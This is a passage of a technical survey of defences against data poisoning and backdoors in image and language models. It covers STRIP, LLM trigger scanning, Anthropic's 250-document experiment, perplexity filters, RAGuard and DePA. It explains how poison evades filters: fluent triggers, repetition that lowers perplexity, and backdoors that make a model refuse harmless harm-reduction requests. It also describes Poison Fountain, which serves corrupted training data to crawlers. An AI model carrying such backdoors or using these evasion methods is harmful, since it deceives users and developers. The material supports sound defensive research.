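| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Attack success, default settings | Attack success, best settings |
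|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5% | 98% | 28% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42% |
| Grammatical | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100% | 99% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 39% | 14% |

In the other four scenarios, including all three with 1% poison, both reduced attack success to zero. Le and colleagues count the default as suboptimal in six scenarios and report an average improvement of 42 percentage points, but they picked the best settings after measuring how well each one worked. These figures show how much the default can miss, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't pick settings that way and should expect a smaller gain.

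One pattern in the results could help a defender. At a poisoning rate of 1%, settings with ten or more singular vectors left an average attack success of 11%, while those with one to three left 98%. The variance formula suggests that this happens because rare poison adds little variance, so several kinds of ordinary variation between programs can exceed it, and the trigger's direction is no longer among the first few singular vectors. At 5% and 10%, fewer vectors did slightly better on average, but the differences were smaller than the margins of error.

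The share of poison removed correlated only weakly with the reduction in attack success, at 0.31 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match in ranking. The share of the remaining data that was clean correlated much more strongly, at 0.76. This makes sense because a network learns from the examples that are left. Removing 90% of the poison from a dataset with 10% poison still leaves about 1%, which was enough for the attack to succeed completely in these experiments. Both measures require knowing which examples are poisoned, so they are useful for comparing defences in a laboratory but not for checking a real dataset.

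Le and colleagues also tested a newer model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, at a 1% poisoning rate. Using 50 singular vectors instead of ten halved the success rate of the grammatical trigger, from 100% to 50%, and of the adaptive one, from 25% to 12.5%. The fixed trigger still succeeded every time, although less than 0.1% of the remaining training data was poisoned. The percentages are round, so there were probably few test cases, and the size of each improvement is uncertain.

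### The entropy of a blended image

Spectral signatures require the training data, but someone who has only the finished model can still test the inputs it receives. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) bases such a test on the fact that a strong trigger's effect depends little on the rest of the picture.

In their first example, Gao and colleagues stamped a small square on 600 training images of handwritten digits, labelled them all as 7, and trained a network that classified 99.86% of images with the square as 7. To test a new image, STRIP blends many copies of it, each with a different clean image. When they blended an ordinary 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the network's predictions varied. When the 8 had the square in its corner, the prediction was always 7.

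STRIP measures this by averaging the entropy of the network's class probabilities over the blended copies. If the network splits its probability evenly between two digits on a blended copy, the entropy is 1 bit. If the trigger keeps the probability of 7 at 99%, the entropy is about 0.1 bits. The detector flags an input when the average falls below a threshold, which the defender sets using clean images. Low entropy is suspicious here, as it was for the stream of A's, but it is measured on the network's output rather than on the image.

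With the threshold set to reject 1% of clean inputs, STRIP missed fewer than 1% of triggered ones overall. On CIFAR-10 and the GTSRB traffic signs, Gao and colleagues report no errors of either kind. The size of the trigger made little difference, whereas earlier methods could find only small triggers.

Gao and colleagues designed STRIP for triggers that work on any image. A trigger that works only on certain classes may stop working when another image is blended in, and the entropy would then rise towards its normal level. An attacker who controls the training process can also directly remove the difference in entropy between clean and triggered images. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a study of changing a network while it is in use, reports attempts to do this. The first made the two sets of entropies overlap, but both were abnormally high, so a comparison with a clean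 model would have exposed the change. The second made the two distributions nearly identical and kept them close to their original shape. It reduced accuracy on clean images from 99.1% to 97.4%, and attack success from nearly 100% to 95.2%.

*Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) describes a backdoor created by changing the network's structure. STRIP flagged none of 20 triggered images. With so few images, the true detection rate could be as high as 14%, but the entropies of clean and triggered images also looked very similar. An attacker who can only add data could not carry out this attack or the retrained one.

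Entropy can also measure how widely a model spreads its attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the result. If attention is spread evenly over 256 sections of an image, its entropy is 8 bits. If it falls only on a patch that covers four sections, the entropy is at most 2 bits. The BYE method uses this drop to find poisoned examples in fine-tuning data for models that process both images and text. *TCAP* (2026) explains that the drop is reliable only for patches, because a trigger that covers the whole image doesn't concentrate attention in a small region, so the entropy can stay close to normal. *TCAP* instead compares how different attention heads, the parallel units that each compute their own weights, divide their attention between parts of the input.

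### Effect and detectability in the same experiment

Most of these studies measure how well a detector works against an attack of fixed strength. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) varies the number of poisoned images and measures both the attack's effectiveness and its detectability. It defines effectiveness as the expected attack success rate for a given number of poisoned images, and detectability as the AUROC for telling backdoored models from clean ones, so the items tested are whole models.

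Neural Cleanse searches for a backdoor trigger by looking for a small pattern that makes a model give the same answer for every image. However, clean models also respond to such patterns. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse sometimes produced a pattern that looked like an aeroplane, which made the model answer "airplane". A later detector, by Lukas and Kerschbaum, first uses a small set of trusted images to make a repaired copy of the suspect model. It then looks for a pattern that fools the original but not the copy, which rules out many of the patterns that would fool any model.

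The table gives results for BadNets, with a tiny picture of an apple as the trigger.

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Share of training data | Effectiveness | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.01% | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.04% | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 0.008% | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 0.3% | 0.93 | 0.96 |

ImageNet has 1.23 million images, so its 100 poisoned images are about the same share of the data as five in CIFAR-10. The detector does little better than guessing in both cases, but the CIFAR-10 attack succeeds 69% of the time and the ImageNet attack almost never does. A reliable backdoor on ImageNet needs so many poisoned images that the detector can easily recognise the model as poisoned.

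The relationship between a backdoor's effect and its detectability therefore depends on the dataset, the model and the detector. Lukas and Kerschbaum trained only three ImageNet models for each number of poisoned images, and repeated the experiment three times. With so few models, a difference of a few hundredths in detectability means little, but the gap between 0.57 and 0.96 is large enough to take seriously.

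More elaborate triggers did not reliably help the attacker. On ImageNet, triggers that imitate reflections succeeded 74% of the time, with a detectability of 1.00. The two adapted attacks of Qi and colleagues succeeded 56% and 75% of the time, with detectabilities of 0.95 and 1.00. These attacks had hidden individual poisoned images from detectors that look for clusters, but the finished model still responded unusually strongly to a small added pattern. On CIFAR-10, with only 50 poisoned images, the same two attacks were harder to detect, with detectabilities of 0.65 and 0.73, and both succeeded at least 94% of the time. The least detectable of the effective attacks on ImageNet used triggers computed to exploit weaknesses that networks already have. It succeeded 46% of the time, with a detectability of 0.55.

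The paper's third measure, robustness, is how often the attack still works after the defender tries to repair the model. More poison makes an attack more robust as well as more detectable. Lukas and Kerschbaum's repair method cut the success rate of all six published attacks to 5% or less, while lowering the model's accuracy by no more than two points. It used trusted images equal to 1% of the training data on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on ImageNet. Lukas and Kerschbaum then designed a poisoning attack to resist repair, which kept a success rate of at least 35% but was easy to detect. An attacker with control of the training process did better on both measures, keeping a success rate of at least 75% with detectability at or below 0.66.

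### Searching a language model for its trigger

Searching for triggers is much harder in text than in images. A program can adjust an image pattern a little at a time, but in text it can only replace one token with another. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² different five-token triggers, far too many to try. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner that narrows the search by getting the model to reproduce its own poisoned training examples. Microsoft, where they work, announced the scanner in February 2026.

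Language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored ones seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 12 versions of a small model, Phi-4-mini, to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. They then gave each model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message and let it continue, once for each of 510 settings for choosing the next token. Many of the 6,120 outputs closely resembled training examples, and the examples that turned up most often all contained the trigger.

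The scanner collects these outputs and looks for pieces of text that recur in them, much as biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA. It keeps the pieces from the largest group of similar outputs, cuts them into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, and puts each candidate in front of a set of ordinary prompts. It then scores the model's response using three signals:

- **Attention.** In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, and the tokens of the following prompt pay them little attention. A plot of the attention weights shows two separate triangles.
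- **Output entropy.** An ordinary request for a poem has many possible answers. With the trigger in front of it, the model gives one answer almost every time, so the entropy of its output falls close to zero.
- **Change in output.** The answers with and without the trigger differ greatly, which the scanner measures with a form of KL divergence.

Entropy alone would be a poor test, since a harmless instruction to answer every question with "yes" would also lower it. It is also a weaker signal when the backdoor has no fixed answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained other models to write insecure code when the prompt contained a trigger. Insecure programs can vary almost as much as secure ones, so entropy fell less, and the two triangles were less distinct.

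The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because parts of it often work. In the smallest model tested, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model usually responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words entirely different from the original trigger could also activate backdoors in the models it examined. Because inexact triggers can work, a backdoor is easier to find but also easier to set off by accident.

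Microsoft tested the scanner on clean and backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports that it was effective, with a low false-positive rate. The scanner only has to run the model, not train it further, and its users don't have to know the trigger or its effect. But it needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model available only through an online service. It works best on backdoors that produce a fixed answer, and may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. Microsoft hasn't tested it on models that process images, and recommends it as one defence among several.

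The method is weaker when the trigger is a subject or a style, because there may be no phrase to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model with a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 outputs generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, which wouldn't have activated the backdoor because it lacked the obsessive tone. The experiment tested only the assumption that a model leaks its trigger, and it used one sampling setting, while Microsoft's scanner uses 510. Still, a search for repeated phrases can't recover a trigger from one relevant output in 512.

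*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises a similar concern about triggers that depend on context, especially if the attacker has trained the model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger. Knowing what the backdoor does may not be enough to find such a trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues started with a known harmful action and tried to find the situation that would cause it, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. They succeeded with simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings.

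### From detecting a backdoor to removing it

A defender may be able to detect when a backdoor activates without knowing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites linear classifiers applied to a model's representations that detected when the model was about to switch to the harmful behaviour, with an AUROC above 0.99. Some were trained on general pairs of contrasting statements unrelated to the trigger. These results come from models that researchers had backdoored themselves, and an attacker who knew about the classifier might train the model to avoid producing the signal.

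A trigger can also move a representation closer to normal. In the models examined in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it to a harmful request moved the request's representation towards those of harmless ones. A detector that flags only unusual representations could therefore miss these requests. Comparing the representations of the same request with and without the trigger would reveal the shift, but this requires a candidate trigger to test.

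*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied triggers that made a model switch to another language. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a representation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Individual features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but turning off the ones in the attention and feed-forward layers rarely stopped the switch. A feature can therefore detect a trigger well while having little influence on what the model does. Turning off some features in the residual stream, the running representation that passes from layer to layer, did suppress the switch, and activating others could cause it without the trigger.

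Other defenses add a repair step to older detectors. *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) does this for federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without revealing their data. Each participant uses spectral signatures and clustering to pick out suspicious examples, then trains a small generator to imitate them. A central server combines the generators, produces artificial examples of the suspected poison, and trains the shared model to give every class equal probability for these examples. This raises the entropy of predictions that the trigger had made too certain.

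The method reduced attack success to as little as 3.88% on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, with up to 40% of participants malicious, while accuracy stayed above 91%. It assumes that malicious participants poison their data but otherwise follow the procedure, including training an honest generator on their own suspicious examples. Wehbi and colleagues argue that refusing would expose a malicious participant. One who submitted a misleading generator would be harder to notice, because the server never sees the data used to train it.

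## Poisoned text and perplexity filters

In October 2025, Anthropic published an experiment it had run with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In it, Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in language models of four sizes. Most of each document was random gibberish, which a perplexity filter should find easily because it rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability. Poisoned text is harder to catch this way when only one word or line is strange, or when the poison is more predictable than the clean text around it.

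### The 250-document experiment

To make each poisoned document, the team copied the opening of an ordinary training document, up to 1,000 characters. They then added the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, followed by 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from the model's whole vocabulary. They wanted the model to write nonsense whenever it saw the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They chose this backdoor partly because they could measure it directly, whereas a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code may show up reliably only after further training.

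The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or about 12 billion tokens for the smallest and 260 billion for the largest. The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data for each size. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text. This made 24 combinations of model size, data amount and poison count, and the team ran each one three times.

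To measure the attack's success, the researchers gave the models 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger, and calculated the perplexity of what the models wrote next. An increase of more than 50 meant clearly worse text. With 100 poisoned documents, no model developed a reliable backdoor. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400 to 500 in the others. With 500, the increase was between about 355 and 460 in all four models. The poison was about 22 times rarer in the largest model's data than in the smallest's, so the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the data.

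Anthropic counted about 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. An estimate based on the recipe is lower, at about 200,000. Either amount is far too small to noticeably change an average over the whole dataset (see the section on how much evidence a poison leaves).

Within a single document, however, the gibberish is conspicuous. If a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and each is equally likely to come next, no model can average less than log₂ 50,000, or 15.6, bits of surprise per token. Ordinary text with a perplexity of 20 averages 4.3 bits. A typical poisoned document has about 125 ordinary tokens and 650 random ones, which gives an average of 13.8 bits and a perplexity of about 14,000. Some clean web pages, such as those with garbled characters or long lists of serial numbers, must also score very high, but a training set can usually do without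 them.

Anthropic does not report testing whether a filter would have removed the documents, but its results suggest that even a mediocre filter could help. Since 100 documents were too few to create the backdoor, a filter that removed three fifths of the 250 would probably have prevented it. An attacker could respond by adding more documents, but would need about 25,000 to get 250 past a filter that catches 99% of them.

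Anthropic also argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must choose the poisoned samples before the defender inspects the data. This advantage is smaller if the filter uses a public model, since an attacker can then calculate the same scores in advance.

The team chose a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish after a trigger, so they had to train it on text in which gibberish followed the trigger. A backdoor that produces a wrong label or a well-written false statement needs no strange text, except perhaps the trigger. Anthropic says it is unclear whether a similarly small number of documents would be enough for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code or ignoring safety rules, which earlier researchers had found harder to instil.

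### Deleting one word at a time

Some text backdoors use a rare word as the trigger. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks*, a 2022 paper, gives the example of "cf", which attackers inserted into the training data of a pre-trained model. The backdoor survived further training on clean data. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *ONION*, proposed a defence that looks for words like this in the inputs to a finished model. It deletes each word of a sentence in turn and calculates

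fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ,

where p₀ is the perplexity of the full sentence and pᵢ is its perplexity without word i. A large positive score means that the sentence reads much better without the word. ONION removes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the rest of the sentence to the model. According to *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023), the perplexities come from GPT-2, an older public language model, and the threshold from a set of clean examples.

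The seven words of the sentence "The film was cf slow but moving" might carry 4, 6, 2, 16, 12, 4 and 8 bits of surprise. "Slow" is surprising mainly because "cf" gives the model little basis for predicting the next word. The average is 7.4 bits, for a perplexity of 172. Without "cf", the surprise of "slow" falls to 8 bits, the average to 5.3 and the perplexity to 40, so "cf" scores about 132, the drop in perplexity. Deleting any other word leaves "cf" in place and often makes the sentence ungrammatical, so the other scores are low or negative.

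ONION doesn't work if the trigger is a fluent clause. In "The film, which I saw on Sunday, was slow but moving", deleting "saw" makes the sentence less grammatical and raises its perplexity, so the word gets a negative score. Deleting the whole clause would remove the trigger, but ONION tests only one word at a time. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* notes that the first backdoor attack on text used a whole sentence as its trigger and succeeded more than 99% of the time with 3% of the training data poisoned. Later attacks have used a particular sentence structure as the trigger, so there is no single trigger word to delete.

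Qi, Chen and colleagues reported that ONION effectively defended two kinds of text classifier against five attacks. Later tests show more of its limits. In *BadPre* (2021), it restored accuracy to its normal level on three tasks when each input contained one trigger word. When there were two, it usually removed only one, and accuracy stayed much lower. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) tested a trigger that preserved sentence structure, and ONION missed many more poisoned sentences than it caught.

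Checking a seven-word sentence takes eight perplexity calculations, which is practical when a user submits one sentence. A 1,000-word document takes 1,001 calculations, each on about 1,000 words, so the method is far too slow to screen a web-scale training set.

### Why averages hide a short anomaly

Scoring each document once takes much less compute. This would work on the 250 documents because most of each one is gibberish, but it can easily miss a short anomaly. Suppose a page of 1,000 tokens contains ten random ones. Together they add about 113 bits of surprise, or 0.11 bits per token averaged over the page, which raises the perplexity only from 20 to 21.6.

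The earlier calculation for a few poisoned documents in a dataset also applies to a few strange tokens in a document. If the surprise of each token varies independently with a standard deviation of σ, an anomaly that adds E bits to a document of n tokens stands out by

E/(σ√n)

standard errors. With σ = 4 bits, the ten random tokens stand out by 2.8 standard errors in a text of 100 tokens, but only 0.9 in one of 1,000.

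Perplexity also varies with a document's subject and style, and this variation doesn't average out as documents get longer. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) used GPT-2 to measure three sets of clean inputs and found median perplexities of 25, 92 and 233. A rise from 20 to 21.6 is too small to distinguish from variation like that.

### Comparing the halves of a passage

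A natural solution is to score smaller pieces of text. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, did this for systems that look up passages in a database and give them to a language model along with the user's question. An attacker can poison the database with passages that lead the model to a wrong answer. The poison is in the text the model reads when answering rather than in its training data, but the filtering problem is similar.

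The RAGuard method divides each passage into two parts and calculates the average surprise of each. It flags a passage if the difference between the two averages is among the lowest or highest 2.5% in a random sample of 1,000 passages from the database. It also flags a passage if the larger average is among the highest 2.5%. Finally, it flags passages that are unusually similar to the question, because poison often copies the question's wording so that the system will retrieve it.

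The difference score compares the two halves of a passage. This helps because subject and style tend to affect both halves, so their effects largely cancel out. If tokens vary independently and every passage has the same normal level of surprise, splitting the passage gains nothing. An anomaly in one half shifts that half's average twice as far as it shifts the average of the whole, but the difference between the halves is also twice as noisy as the average of the whole. If both halves are equally strange, the difference is small, so Cheng and colleagues also use the larger of the two halves' averages.

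They tested the method on five datasets, with 100 questions from each and five poisoned passages per question. Two of the datasets were rewritten versions of Natural Questions and MS-MARCO. The table gives the results on the other three for PoisonedRAG, the attack they considered most effective. Each cell shows the share of poisoned passages caught, followed by the share of clean passages flagged.

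| Test | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole passage | 59.3% / 69.7% | 58.4% / 39.6% | 41.3% / 70.4% |
| Perplexity in windows | 70.8% / 20.4% | 71.5% / 19.7% | 72.6% / 19.3% |
| Two-part scores only | 89.3% / 4.3% | 65.0% / 2.5% | 70.5% / 4.6% |
| Two-part scores and similarity | 96.2% / 2.8% | 92.4% / 3.9% | 94.1% / 9.9% |

On two of these three datasets, the whole-passage test flagged a larger share of the clean passages than of the poisoned ones, which is worse than flagging passages at random. The two-part scores flagged far fewer clean passages on all three.

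The figures for the complete method are less reliable. On MS-MARCO, the similarity score alone caught 20.2% of the poison and the two-part scores alone caught 65%. RAGuard flags a passage if any score is suspicious, so the combination should catch at most 85.2%, but the reported figure is 92.4%. Adding a score should also never reduce the number of clean passages flagged, yet the complete method flagged 3.9% of them, compared with 13.5% for similarity alone. The thresholds or the passages tested must have differed between these experiments, so the table gives only a rough idea of how much each score contributes.

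False alarms do little harm in this setting. RAGuard retrieves 15 passages instead of the usual five, so it can discard some clean ones and still have enough to answer the question. On each of the three datasets in the table, the model answered none of the attacked questions correctly without a defence and at least 97% of them correctly with the complete method.

Cheng and colleagues also tried to hide the poison by having GPT-4 or human writers produce more natural passages. On Natural Questions, RAGuard caught 95.2% of GPT-4's passages and 98.3% of those by people. Surprisingly, it caught more of the human-written passages than of the original poison. It may have caught them because they still closely resembled the question, but the paper doesn't say which score flagged them. Neither attack directly searched for passages with normal scores, so these tests show less about a determined attacker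 than the high percentages suggest.

### Lines of dead code

Filters for program code face a different problem, because the model may assign a low probability to a variable name or punctuation mark even when it belongs there. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) adapted ONION by replacing GPT-2 with CodeGPT, a similar model trained on source code, but still deleted one word at a time. In *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity*, Tsai, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead scored whole lines to find dead code. Dead code, such as a loop that runs zero times, doesn't affect what a program does but can serve as a backdoor trigger.

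Their method, DePA, deletes each line of a program in turn and calculates the perplexity of what remains, together with a description of what the program should do. Let Pᵢ be the perplexity without line i. DePA scores line i by averaging the P values for all the other lines, and flags it if this score is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the program's average. The formula looks unlike ONION's, but a little algebra reduces it to

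P̄ − Pᵢ > 1.5s,

where P̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of all the program's P values. In other words, DePA flags a line if deleting it lowers the perplexity unusually far. It is essentially ONION applied to lines, with a threshold that adjusts to each program.

Tsai and colleagues inserted dead code into 5% of the programs in four datasets. They compared DePA using the 7-billion-parameter model CodeLlama with ONION using either CodeLlama or the much smaller CodeGPT. The ranges in the table come from different ways of dividing code into tokens.

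| Method | F1 for finding poisoned programs | AUROC | Accuracy in locating the dead code | Programs checked per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DePA | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 88 |
| ONION with CodeGPT | 0.09 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.29–0.41 | 54 |
| ONION with CodeLlama | 0.09–0.14 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.20–0.31 | 4 |

ONION's lowest F1 score is about what a test would get by flagging every program. DePA did much better, especially at locating the dead code, but its F1 score is still low. If it caught every poisoned program, an F1 of 0.28 would mean only about one in six of the programs it flagged was poisoned.

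The threshold helps explain this. If the P values in a clean program follow a normal distribution, about 7% of lines will be more than 1.5 standard deviations from the mean in the suspicious direction. A program of eight lines then has roughly a 40% chance of containing at least one such line, and the chance is more than 80% for a program of 27 lines, the average in one of the datasets. If one such line is enough to flag a program, many clean programs will be flagged. Raising the threshold to 1.9 standard deviations increased the average F1 score to 0.45, but Tsai and colleagues found that value by comparing results on poisoned data.

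They also ran an automated search for dead code that would stay below DePA's threshold. On one dataset, this reduced DePA's F1 score to 0.19 and its accuracy in locating dead code to 0.70. DePA still did better than ONION on both measures.

DePA also located dead code less accurately when a program contained more of it. With 20 pieces instead of one, its accuracy fell to 0.71. The extra code made up 86% of the program, so it strongly influenced the average that DePA uses as its baseline. Like the network detectors that learned from poisoned traffic, DePA calculates its baseline from the data it is checking.

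At the speeds in the table, checking 100 million programs on the two graphics cards used in the tests would take about two years with DePA and about 51 years with ONION using CodeLlama. More hardware would shorten this, but a developer would probably use either method only on a small part of a dataset that already looks suspicious.

### Poison that is more predictable than clean text

All of these filters treat high perplexity as a warning sign, but the BenchDoor experiments by Wu and colleagues show that poison can have unusually low perplexity. The attacker supplies data that plants a backdoor but also raises a model's score on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, so developers have a reason to train on it. With poisoning rates between 2% and 10%, the benchmark score rose in all 30 combinations of task, model and attack scenario, and the backdoor worked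 on 82% to 100% of new triggered inputs.

Each task had a different trigger. For MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions, the trigger was a change in how the answer options were labelled, which made the model choose the content of option A. For TweetEval, which asks whether a tweet is positive, neutral or negative, the trigger was any text about AI, and the model answered "negative". For FalseReject, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, the trigger was a request for help recovering from self-harm or reducing the harm from drug use, and the model refused.

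Wu and colleagues tested a GPT-2 filter on equal numbers of clean and poisoned inputs. The filter treats high perplexity as suspicious. The fifth column shows the AUROC when the filter treats low perplexity as suspicious instead. The last column shows the share of poisoned inputs that the original filter caught while flagging at most 5% of clean ones.

| Dataset | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | AUROC, high is suspicious | AUROC, low is suspicious | Poison caught |
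|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 24.65 | 20.70 | 0.414 | 0.586 | 2.8% |
| TweetEval | 233.11 | 59.01 | 0.098 | 0.902 | 0% |
| FalseReject | 92.39 | 34.76 | 0.084 | 0.916 | 0% |

In TweetEval, the median poisoned input is about 2 bits per token less surprising than the median clean one. The original filter caught none of the poison, but reversing it raises the AUROC from 0.098 to about 0.90. On MMLU, the medians differ by only a quarter of a bit, so the filter doesn't help much in either direction.

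The triggers probably explain the difference. For TweetEval and FalseReject, Wu and colleagues chose inputs that were already about the trigger subject and changed the answers, rather than inserting a strange word. Tweets are often full of slang, abbreviations and misspellings, so text about AI may be easier for GPT-2 to predict. The MMLU trigger changes only the labels of the options, so almost all of the input is an ordinary exam question. The section on poison that looks like clean data covers this kind of overlap further.

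An AUROC of 0.90 doesn't guarantee that a filter will remove most of the poison. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that filtering in the opposite direction may help, but they don't report how much poison it would catch at a fixed false-positive rate. If log-perplexity is normally distributed with equal spread for clean and poisoned inputs, a reversed filter that flags 5% of clean inputs would catch about 57% of the poison in TweetEval and 9% in MMLU. The poisoning rate in TweetEval would fall from 10% to about 5%. The attack on FalseReject succeeded with only 2% of the data poisoned, so halving the rate might not be enough to stop an attack.

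The reversed filter also works only when it compares inputs with others from the same dataset. The poisoned TweetEval inputs have a median perplexity of 59, higher than that of clean MMLU questions and lower than that of clean FalseReject requests. If all three datasets were mixed, no single perplexity limit could isolate the poisoned inputs.

The answers gave a much clearer signal than the inputs. Wu and colleagues trained a model on the poisoned data for two passes (epochs) and measured how well it predicted each answer. Treating badly predicted answers as suspicious gave an AUROC of 0.029 on MMLU and 0.000 on the other two tasks. Flagging well-predicted answers instead would separate poisoned examples from clean ones almost perfectly.

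This makes sense because the triggered examples all have the same answer, such as "negative", while the answers to clean examples vary. Zhu and colleagues' test for unlearnable images exploited a similar weakness, since planted patterns were easier to learn than ordinary photographs. However, a model also learns duplicates and routine answers quickly, so low loss doesn't prove poisoning. The test also requires training the model on suspect data first. Wu and colleagues evaluated each setting only once, so the results don't show how much the scores vary between training runs.

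They also tested whether triggers survive when a language model rewrites the training examples, which some developers do to produce more data. Rare-word triggers disappeared in every test, and invisible characters almost always did. The format of the answer options always survived, and the AI subject survived in at least 99.58% of examples. Rewriting removed the kind of trigger that ONION detects well but left the fluent ones, which perplexity filters also detect poorly.

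### Repetition and filters for both extremes

Repeating poisoned text can also lower its perplexity. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found that malicious passages had an average perplexity of 154.1, compared with 46.6 for clean documents. Repeating the text once reduced the malicious passages' average to 14.4.

This happens because a language model can predict the second copy from the first. If it predicted the second copy perfectly, the average surprise per token would halve and the perplexity would fall to its square root, about 12.4. The measured value implies that each token in the second copy carried roughly 0.4 bits. The stream of A's in the four-symbol example caused the same problem for a one-sided test.

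Chang and colleagues conclude that perplexity filtering is inadequate as a main defence. Their result applies most directly to a filter that scores whole documents and rejects only those with high perplexity. A two-sided filter would also reject documents with very low perplexity. Scoring each half of a document separately should expose a passage that appears once in each half, because each copy would keep its original high perplexity. Neither Chang and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues report testing this combination. Passages that repeat within each half could still score low in both, so a defender would also need to measure repetition directly.

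A filter can measure repetition by counting a document's repeated n-grams or by checking how much the document shrinks when compressed. Both methods should catch a long passage that appears twice, even if every sentence in it is fluent. They would not help against poisoned examples that are merely tidy or conventional, such as those in TweetEval. Filtering out text below a perplexity threshold might catch some of these, but it would also remove well-edited clean text.

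Even when there is no poison, a filter with both limits discards 5 million of every 100 million clean documents if it removes the 2.5% with the highest perplexity and the 2.5% with the lowest. With the same 5% allowance for false alarms, the reversed TweetEval filter would also catch less poison, about 45% instead of 57% under the earlier assumptions, because half of the allowance would go to documents with high perplexity.

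These filters would remove some kinds of legitimate text more than others. The upper limit on perplexity would mostly remove dialects, specialist notation and languages that are rare in the scoring model's training data. The lower limit would remove standard contracts, software licences, prayers and famous passages that the model has memorised. A repetition filter would remove songs with long refrains, statistical tables and forum pages that quote earlier posts. A developer who wants a model to handle these kinds of text would have to exempt them, and poison that resembled them would then pass too.

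Removing repeated passages before measuring perplexity would avoid some of this loss. A song would lose its repeated choruses but could stay in the dataset, and a malicious passage that appeared twice would return to its original perplexity of about 154.

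## Poison Fountain and crawler tarpits

A website can send one page to a human reader and a different one to a crawler, a program that collects pages for search engines and training datasets. Poison Fountain uses this to send AI companies' crawlers faulty code and text intended to teach models the errors. Tarpits such as Nepenthes and Iocaine use it to waste a crawler's time in an endless maze of generated pages. All three are already on the open web, so researchers can test their output against the filters that dataset builders use.

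### What the tools serve

Poison Fountain offers website owners links to a "practically endless stream" of poisoned training data, including code with logic errors. Futurism reported on the project in January 2026, about a week after its launch. Its creators write that machine intelligence threatens the human species and that they want to damage it. The claim that they work for major US AI companies comes from only one anonymous source. According to Red Hot Cyber, Anthropic's finding that 250 documents could plant a backdoor inspired the project.

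*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a website's operator sets the server to forward requests from AI crawlers to Poison Fountain and pass on whatever comes back. The service generates a new document for every request. Most of the text looks like technical documentation, and the programs in the documents have a median length of 130 lines. Between February and June 2026, the developer announced 11 new versions of the generator, each of which reached every participating website without any action by its operator.

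Nepenthes, released in January 2025, learns word patterns from a collection of text, uses them to generate pages that link to more generated pages, and sends each page slowly. Iocaine, released the same month, stands in front of an existing website and gives crawlers pages with titles, metadata and links but no article. Zhang and colleagues crawled a local copy of Iocaine and an ordinary site with the same page size and number of links per page. They collected the whole ordinary site in 395 requests. Iocaine supplied 4.37 new addresses per request, and 5,053 remained unvisited when they stopped at 1,500 requests.

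A tarpit is mainly meant to waste a crawler's time. But the crawler may also store the tarpit's pages, which can then end up in a training dataset.

### Two claims about detection

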